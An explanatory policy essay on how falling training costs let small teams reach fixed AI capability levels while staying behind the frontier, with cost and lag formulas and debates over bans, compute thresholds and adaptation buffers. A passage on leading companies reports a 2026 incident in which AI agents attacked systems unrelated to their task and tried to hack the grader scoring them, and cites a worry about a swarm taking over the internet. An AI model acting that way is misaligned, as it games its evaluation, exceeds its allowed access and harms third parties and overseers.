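# Fixed capability thresholds and the moving frontier: how to judge what a small team could build

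## Two ways to measure what a small team can build

Training an advanced AI system takes a great many specialised chips, and the cost of training the most advanced systems has grown several-fold a year since about 2020. But better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of matching any existing system, so dangerous AI may not stay limited to the few very rich companies or states that can afford to build the most advanced systems. A government that wants to prohibit dangerous AI therefore has to decide whether to compare a small private team with the best systems of the day or with a level of capability fixed in advance. The two comparisons give different answers, and the difference grows each year.

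Suppose a five-person team has $43,000 to spend on rented chips in 2019 and in every later year. OpenAI spent roughly that much in 2019 to train GPT-2, then among the most capable language models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reconstructed the cost from the use of 32 Google chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy reports beating GPT-2's score on the same 22 tests in about three hours, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73.

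One measure is whether the team can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable that exist at the time. In 2019 it could at least pay for the computing. By July 2026 the most expensive training run had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. That is thousands of times the team's budget. The other measure is whether the team can build a model that does what GPT-2 did. In 2019 it could do so once, with nothing left over. In 2026 the same team could do so nearly six hundred times on the same budget. GPT-2 is harmless and serves here only as a fixed target.

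The $43,000 covers only computing. When Epoch AI broke down the development costs of several frontier models, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total, so a budget for chips understates what a project costs.

### Training, compute and thresholds

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers track its progress by its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the training rewards success.

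Each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Epoch AI converts operations into money with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Karpathy's run used about 24 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, so if the chips ran at a little under half that speed, the run took about 4×10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, more than ten million times as many.

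Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), in which McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little training compute a given capability requires. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data.

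Whether a model counts as "frontier" always depends on the date. For a study of training times, Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out. Other definitions go by capability. Under any of these definitions, a model that qualified in 2020 would not qualify in 2026, even though its capabilities have not changed.

A fixed capability threshold specifies what a system must be able to do, and any system that can do it meets the threshold, no matter what other systems exist by then. AI companies already include such thresholds in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes policies that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear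 weapons. An assessor can test for this by asking novices to carry out a simulated sequence of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much more often those with the model succeed.

A prohibition regime here means a law or treaty that bans training AI beyond some limit and enforces the ban against everyone, including people who never agreed to it. The ban is ultimately meant to prevent a capability. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a regime meant to act before training ends needs a proxy for capability. This is usually a compute limit, a legal cap on the FLOP used to train a single model. The capability achievable under a given cap depends on algorithmic efficiency, so it changes from year to year.

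### A fixed target getting cheaper: AlexNet

The simplest measured case comes from image recognition. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off the modern wave of interest in the technique with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's "top-5" accuracy of 79.1 percent, meaning that the right label is among the model's five best guesses for that share of images. They trained a series of newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each one used until it reached that accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

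By 2019 the target took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations in each pass. The required compute halved every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year. That yearly factor is catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a result someone has already achieved. Chips also improved by a factor of 11 over the same period on the original Moore's law trend, and the two gains multiply. If prices followed that trend, the cost of reaching this one target fell by a factor of about 480 in seven years.

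The 44-fold figure is less precise than it looks. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after about two thirds of its training, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. The rate also varied by task. The compute needed to reach a harder ImageNet target fell at almost the same pace as for the AlexNet one, while in machine translation the compute for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years. The sample was small, and every task in it had attracted heavy investment and visible progress. The count also excludes the failed experiments before the final training run, which a team copying a known result can largely skip but a team developing its own method cannot.

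The measurement also starts only when a system first reaches the target, so it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this earlier progress was larger, since scaling up an older game-playing method to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute. This limit matters for any law about future systems, because a capability that no system has yet shown has no initial compute figure from which to project a decline.

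None of this weakens the direction of the result, which also holds in dollar terms. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, opens with the example of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The current rate of decline for language models is more contested, but all the estimates show costs falling.

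### The access effect and the performance effect

AlexNet does not show that small teams are catching up with large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the standard explanation in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe a graph of a model's performance against the money spent on training compute. The curve rises because more spending buys a better model. Each year, the whole curve shifts as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

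The horizontal shift in the curve is an access effect, because any given level of performance now costs less and more people can afford it. The vertical shift is a performance effect, since everyone gets a better model for the same money. That includes the richest developer, whose best model was the frontier before the shift and whose next model is the new frontier.

Pilz and colleagues describe three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none can reach some "Capability X". The large investor reaches it after one round of improvement, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor is well past X and may have found a more dangerous capability, Y.

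A model trained for about $1,000 is now much better than it used to be, but it is also much further from the frontier. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person built in the evenings and trained on rented chips. It scores 0.384 on the CORE test suite, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2 and 0.310 for an earlier recipe by Karpathy that cost about the same as Vergnes's. Meanwhile, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

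Suppose i dollars of training compute buys performance f(i, t) in year t. A team with budget i reaches a fixed level P when f(i, t) is at least P. If improvements continue, f rises from year to year, and almost any budget is eventually enough. The team matches a leading developer that spends L when f(i, t) is at least f(L, t). Because more money always buys more performance in the same year, this is true exactly when i is at least L, whatever the year. Efficiency gains that everyone shares therefore help the team reach a fixed level but don't help it catch up with the frontier.

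Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithms became about 25 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. On those figures, a group that matched the largest experiments in 2012 and kept using the same amount of compute would have had 25 times as much effective compute by 2018, but the largest experiments would have had 300,000 times as much as the group.

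The performance effect, which raises the leaders' capabilities along with everyone else's, is relevant to whether a small team can reach the frontier, while the access effect is relevant to whether it can reach a fixed level.

Pilz and colleagues relax three assumptions of the simple model. The first is that every developer's spending stays constant. In fact, leaders have raised theirs much faster than anyone else, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5-fold a year. This widens the gap to the frontier but does not stop other developers from reaching a fixed level of capability. The second assumption is that everyone has the same algorithms, but leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret, which would slow the access effect for outsiders. The third is that developers use only models they trained themselves, but anyone can download the trained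 parameters of an open-weight model and run it without paying for training.

The two measures can also converge. Where a task has a ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does, leaders eventually stop improving and smaller groups catch up. A law that stops the leaders from training anything stronger would also impose a ceiling. The frontier would become a fixed threshold, while research and cheaper chips might continue to increase what smaller groups can build. Pilz and colleagues argue that a long pause in AI development therefore works best when few developers are near the dangerous capability, since the access effect gradually brings more of them within reach. They think that maintaining the pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing resources, and doubt that even this would fully control the spread. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) expressed the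 same worry in *backslashN's Shortform*, calling Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs bad news for treaty proposals that depend on monitoring large clusters.

There are three competing views on what to do about this. The first is to watch the frontier, where new dangers should appear first, and prepare for their spread during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance there and its wide availability. The second is to ban a fixed level of capability and keep everyone below it for as long as the danger lasts. The third is to set a supervised ceiling that rises as oversight improves. According to Kaplan's summary, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a voluntary form of this, in which laboratories would adopt common limits and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models.

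## How the resources a team needs change under each measure

The choice between these views depends partly on timing, meaning how soon a small team could afford a dangerous capability and how far ahead the leaders would be by then. A first estimate needs three yearly rates:

- *a* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If *a* = 3, a given capability needs a third as much training compute each year as it did the year before.
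- *h* is the gain in how many FLOP a dollar buys.
- *g* is the growth in the training compute of frontier models.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million in training compute today, and a private team has $1 million to spend on computing. The $100 million is realistic. On H100 chips running at a little under half their peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 60 million chip-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100, so 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that about 10^26 FLOP would be enough to match Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, using methods that became available after it was trained. A team without those methods would need more compute.

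### The cost of a fixed level

After t years of algorithmic progress, the capability needs only 1/*a*^t of the original FLOP, and each dollar buys *h*^t times as many. The cost K therefore falls by a factor of *a* × *h* every year:

K(t) = K(0) ÷ (a × h)^t

The team can afford the level once K(t) has fallen to its budget, B. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the wait:

years until B is enough = ln(K(0) ÷ B) ÷ ln(a × h)

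Let *h* be 1.4, so that chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, the pace Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips from 2006 to 2021. If *a* is 3, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, and the team can afford the level after about 3.2 years. If *a* is 10, the wait is 1.7 years, and if *a* is 20, it is 1.4 years.

Researchers disagree about the value of *a*. Epoch AI puts it at about 3 for the pretraining of language models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it at 16 to 60, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the wait in years for several budgets, with *h* = 1.4.

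| Budget | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $1 million | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| $100,000 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| $10,000 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Every tenfold cut in the budget adds the same number of years, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between cost and budget. This limits how long a government can delay covert projects by making computing more expensive for them. Chip controls that made every FLOP cost ten times as much would delay such a team by 1.6 years at *a* = 3 and by about eight months at *a* = 20. The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in the starting cost. If the capability really costs $500 million today, the team waits 1.1 years longer at *a* = 3.

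### The lag behind the frontier

Now suppose that the $100 million model is also the best in the world today. The team's lag is the time since the frontier was at the level the team can reach now. To calculate it, count effective compute in units of what the team can afford today. The leader starts with 100 units, and its effective compute grows by a factor of *a* × *g* a year. The team starts with 1, and its effective compute grows by *a* × *h*, since its budget stays the same. The leader was at the team's present level at the time s for which

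100 × (a × g)^s = (a × h)^t

Solving for s and subtracting it from t gives the lag:

lag = [ln(100) + t × ln(g ÷ h)] ÷ ln(a × g)

The lag therefore grows by ln(g ÷ h) ÷ ln(a × g) years each year. With *g* = 4, *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4, the team starts about 1.9 years behind and loses another 0.42 years every year. (The starting figure assumes that the same rates held over the previous two years.)

| Year | Cost of the fixed level | Leader's spending on its largest run | Team's lag, in years |
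|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1.9 |
| 1 | $24 million | $286 million | 2.3 |
| 2 | $5.7 million | $816 million | 2.7 |
| 3 | $1.35 million | $2.3 billion | 3.1 |
| 4 | $0.32 million | $6.7 billion | 3.5 |

After 3.2 years the team can build what was the best model in the world in year 0, so it has reached the fixed level but is exactly 3.2 years behind the leader. The leader now trains with about 2,900 times as much compute as the team, up from 100 times at the start.

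Measuring the lag in years can make a team look closer to the leaders than it is. If *a* is 20, the team starts only 1.1 years behind and falls another 0.24 years behind each year, because the frontier advances faster. Its compute disadvantage is as large as before and grows at the same rate, since better algorithms multiply the effective compute of the team and the leaders equally.

The lag grows whenever *g* is larger than *h*, that is, whenever the leaders raise their spending. In the example, they raise it by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.4, or nearly 2.9, each year. To keep its lag constant, the team would have to raise its own budget at that rate, from $1 million to $8 million after two years and $67 million after four, and it would then no longer be a small team in any useful sense. If the leaders held their spending constant, *g* would equal *h* and the lag would stay the same.

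### Current values of h and g

The best recent estimate of *h* is a little higher than 1.4. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, and found an average gain of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent). Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The rate over a longer period is similar. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as much work, so performance per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year.

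Those figures use purchase prices and peak speeds from specification sheets. They also price Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, which no small team can get.

A team with $1 million would probably rent chips, and rents have recently risen. In Sarı's index, the median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For a team renting chips of that generation throughout, *h* was about 0.92, so each dollar bought less computing every year. This figure is rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes a 40 percent rise in H100 rents to a surge of demand from AI companies and users of open models. With *h* = 0.92 and *a* = 3, the team in the example would wait 4.5 years instead of 3.2. Rising rents lengthen the wait, but they don't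 reverse the trend unless *a* is very close to 1.

For *g*, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives growth in spending on the largest runs of about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5. You finds that total spending on computing, which includes running models for customers, grows at similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With *g* = 5, *h* = 1.49 and *a* = 3, the team reaches the fixed level after 3.1 years. It starts 1.7 years behind the frontier and falls another 0.45 years behind each year. With these values, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the same rate as in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety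 organisation.

The estimate of *g* is partly guesswork, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's figures. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not affect the estimate of *g*, but if that factor has grown over time, the true *g* is lower than estimated.

Growth may also slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Unless developers compensated by using more chips, *g* would then fall from 5 to about 3.6. Another constraint is the world's supply of chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than that supply because they still use a limited share of it. Epoch AI points out that once they use most of it, their growth will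 depend on total production. The computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a case study of Anthropic's expansion, argues that money is a less immediate constraint. Even if *g* fell to 2.5, the team would lose about a quarter of a year each year.

### Why cheaper training can increase the leaders' spending

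The lag formula treats *g* as independent of *a*, but efficiency may affect how much the leaders choose to spend. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips, while Epoch AI argued that they would buy more.

Its argument rests partly on the performance effect, which makes a very large training run a better investment, and partly on how customers respond to lower prices. If AI can do work that people now do, a lower price leads customers to replace more of that labour with AI, so total spending on AI can rise even though each task costs less. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the cost of computing falls but usage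 grows so fast that total spending keeps rising.

Axios calls this a Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI supports the conclusion but considers the analogy weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces overall energy use, and results for other resources vary. The history of computers is a closer comparison. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computing infrastructure rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy after the dot-com crash, possibly because most buyers already had what they needed.

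AI spending could level off in the same way if the systems stopped becoming more useful. If they instead replaced human workers in general, Epoch AI thinks spending on computing could rise about a hundredfold as a share of the economy, from 0.6 percent of American output to roughly 60 percent, the share that now goes to labour.

Spending has so far risen as efficiency improved, so efficiency does not always reduce spending. This is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase, since investors who expected large profits from AI might have spent heavily anyway. The effect also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations to work at very large scale, which gives leading developers a reason to train larger models. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly helps other developers catch up.

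If Epoch AI is right, fast algorithmic progress helps a small team reach the fixed level sooner but leaves it further behind the frontier. Suppose *a* is 10. The team reaches the fixed level in 1.7 years whatever the leaders do. Each year it falls another 0.28 years behind the frontier if *g* stays at 4, or 0.40 years if the leaders respond to better algorithms by doubling *g* to 8. Someone who looks only at the frontier could find the larger yearly loss reassuring, although the team's own capabilities are the same in both cases.

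### When a ban stops the frontier

Now suppose that a prohibition regime succeeds, and from year 0 nobody trains a model better than today's best. The leader's effective compute stays at 100 units while the team's continues to grow by *a* × *h* a year. The ratio between them is then

100 ÷ (a × h)^t

This is the cost formula with cost expressed as a multiple of the team's budget. At *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4, the leader's advantage shrinks from 100-fold to 24-fold after one year, 5.7-fold after two and 1.35-fold after three. The team catches up after 3.2 years. Without the ban, the advantage would have grown to about 2,300-fold after three years.

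The two measures therefore coincide under a working ban. Small teams fall further behind every year while the leaders keep advancing, but this is not evidence of how long a ban on the leaders' advance would hold. The argument that a ban would be safe because small teams are always far behind depends on the leaders continuing to advance, which the ban would stop.

A compute limit alone doesn't freeze the frontier in this way, because effective compute under the cap still grows by a factor of *a* each year. To hold capability constant from a starting cap of 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have to divide the cap by *a* every year. With *a* = 3, the cap would fall to about 3×10^24 FLOP after 3.2 years, which is what the team's $1 million would then buy. From then on, the regulator would have to detect million-dollar projects.

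A ban could also change the rates themselves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in compute, so on its assumptions a ban that cut this investment would lower *a*. If algorithms stopped improving altogether, the team would have to wait 13.7 years for chips alone to improve enough, at *h* = 1.4. But the leaders' demand helped drive up chip rents in 2026, so a ban that removed much of that demand might make chips cheaper for everyone else, at least at first.

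### What the formulas leave out

K covers only the compute for one successful training run. A real project has other costs, and their effect depends on whether they shrink along with the cost of training.

The resources needed for failed experiments do shrink over time, because the experiments use the same chips and algorithms as the final run. If a project's total compute is *m* times that of its final run, the wait grows by ln(*m*) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*) years. A team that used nine times as much compute on experiments as on its final run (*m* = 10) would wait 1.6 years longer at *a* = 3. Most of this burden falls on teams that have to develop their own methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a group with the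 same researchers as a leading laboratory but a hundredth of its research compute would progress about an eighth as fast.

Salaries don't fall with the price of chips. If half of the $1 million went to staff, the team would wait about six months longer at *a* = 3. If the project needed specialists who cost more than $1 million, the team could never afford the project on that budget, no matter how cheap training became. Data can also be a limit that cheaper training doesn't remove. Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that every developer has enough training data, but a capability might depend on data that only a few companies hold.

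The team also needs compute to run the model, and the amount depends on how many copies it runs and for how long. A level that is cheap to reach may therefore still be expensive to use at scale. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has dropped five- to tenfold a year. That is faster than the 4.2-fold yearly fall in training costs at *a* = 3. If *a* is closer to 20, training costs fall 28-fold a year, and the cost of running the model could become the tighter limit.

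The formulas also use one value of *a* for every developer, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little at small scale and much more in large training runs.

The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. A much more extreme guess, in Redwood Research's essay, is that software progress alone would multiply effective compute about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at a company. Anyone with the resulting algorithms could then reach the $100 million level for about $100 in computing. The company would have them first, and how soon a small team could use them would depend on whether they leaked or the company published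 them.

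## The case for watching the frontier and preparing for the spread

Supporters of watching the frontier base their policy on the delay between the leading developers reaching a dangerous capability and a small team reaching it. If the small team gets there three years later, nobody should be surprised. Supporters want governments to concentrate on the few developers who train the largest models, learn from them which dangers are coming, and prepare for each one before it spreads. This would spare the state from having to police everyone who owns a few chips, which a ban on a fixed level of capability would eventually require.

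### Why new dangers should appear at the leading companies

Because the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead, Pilz and colleagues expect them to reach most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They cite GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which had skills in mathematics and coding that earlier models lacked. Some capabilities appear abruptly after a small increase in compute, as three-digit addition did in language models. When that happens, only the biggest spenders have the capability until training gets cheaper.

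In a 2026 incident at OpenAI that fits this pattern, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes that nobody was hurt and that other companies, including his own, have had similar but milder incidents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Whether or not his timing is right, the warning came from leading companies while the damage was still small.

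Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities, but not all, to appear first in large general-purpose models. They point out that biological design tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, could help someone develop a weapon, and a small team could train such a tool before any large developer does. AlphaFold needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Developers can also overlook what their own models can do, and the danger may then become apparent only after the model is widely available.

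Large developers are easy to identify because training a frontier model takes a very large computing cluster, which governments can oversee. Finding out what happens inside the companies is harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders currently can't see this, and proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The evaluation organisation METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about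 risk.

A government that relies on early warning therefore needs its own access, or evaluators it trusts. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November 2026. Some reporting is already compulsory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

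### What governments would do with the delay

Pilz and colleagues call the adaptation buffer the critical period. They want governments to set up information-sharing with the leading companies so that officials hear of a new dangerous capability early, and they suggest making it mandatory if necessary. Governments would then choose between making the capability less harmful and slowing its spread.

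Much of the work of reducing harm has little to do with AI. Even if a model can explain how to make a pathogen, a government can control laboratory equipment and require synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders. Leading developers' models can also help, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them with weaker models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and flag deviations such as phishing emails or malicious DNA designs.

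Pilz and colleagues warn that companies may have little incentive to build such defences, so governments may have to pay for them. Some would also need intrusive powers. A cyberdefence system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring private messages.

Governments could slow the spread by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Developers could help by keeping the parameters of dangerous models private while giving vetted researchers controlled access. Publishing the parameters ends the critical period immediately, because nobody can recall the copies.

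A government can use only the part of the delay that follows disclosure. In the example of the $1 million team and the $100 million capability, the delay was 3.2 years at *a* = 3 and 1.4 years at *a* = 20. If the developer takes six months to discover and report the capability, and defences take two years to build, the government finishes about eight months early in the slow case and more than a year late in the fast one. Better testing at the leading companies would help in both cases, but in the fast one even instant disclosure would leave the government seven months late.

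### Toner's argument against nonproliferation

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner developed the idea into a case against permanent restrictions. She accepts most of the premises behind such restrictions. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that current defences could not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such models out of almost everyone's hands indefinitely. Restricting them this way would mean tracking advanced chips, locking down model parameters and building safeguards against misuse into the models.

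Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. Uranium requirements have not fallen this way, but Toner writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

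Toner therefore separates policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. She considers export controls on chips a realistic tool for the frontier because they can limit how many groups can build clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, though they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. For misuse, where the danger comes from a fixed capability, she proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer.

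Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and Toner supports modest friction of this kind. Forecasting can also lengthen it by starting it earlier, because governments can begin to prepare once they clearly see a capability coming. She considers trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological weapons especially useful for this. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear enough forecast to conclude that the buffer for that capability had already begun, which would mean governments have now had well over a year to prepare.

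She sketches how they might use such time, while stressing that she is no expert in either field:

- For cyberattacks, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, get the best models built into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack.
- For biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

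Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or the operators of power grids might be too slow to change. A new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would help if AI systems escaped human control, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

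Toner and supporters of nonproliferation may disagree less than it seems. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders get new capabilities before attackers do, which is close to her own position. She still disagrees with those who want the restrictions to last.

### Resilience as the main defence

Some researchers put even more weight on preparation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They think the speed of AI's effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.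 They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that it "must become central".

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a fuller case for resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could remove it. A country that had neglected its other defences in reliance on the chokepoint would then suffer more than if the restriction had never existed. Resilience spreads the defences across hospitals, software companies, DNA suppliers and many others, so a failure in one place does less damage.

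Their main evidence comes from cybersecurity. Automated tools have for years searched for vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems and could fix the flaws they found. Companies responded to the early network worms by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and distributing fixes faster. Governments did not restrict computers or the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that, for a period, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

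The comparison is less reassuring for biology, because nobody can distribute a fix for the human body overnight. The argument for biology rests on the practical steps between information and an attack. An attacker still has to obtain materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and governments can intervene at each of those points whether or not AI supplied the information.

The resilience position depends less on a long buffer than Toner's does. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, and they treat this as a reason to invest in defences immediately. A few months is too short to rebuild the security of hospitals and power grids after a warning. If the gap is that short, most of the work has to happen before anyone finds the specific danger, and watching the frontier mainly helps governments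 decide what to do first.

Governments have done little of this work so far. Kapoor and Narayanan call the policy response underwhelming and attribute it to the number of agencies, legislators and private organisations that have to act together. Restricting a few AI companies, by contrast, takes only a decision by the executive. This explanation also counts against their own proposal, because a defence that requires unusually good government may not be ready when it is needed.

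### A threshold that moves with the frontier

In law, the view takes the form of a threshold tied to the largest existing model. Current laws mostly use fixed numbers, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives as 10^25 FLOP for the European Union and 10^26 for California and New York. A fixed number covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. When an Anthropic-drafted bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP circulated in the US Congress in October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

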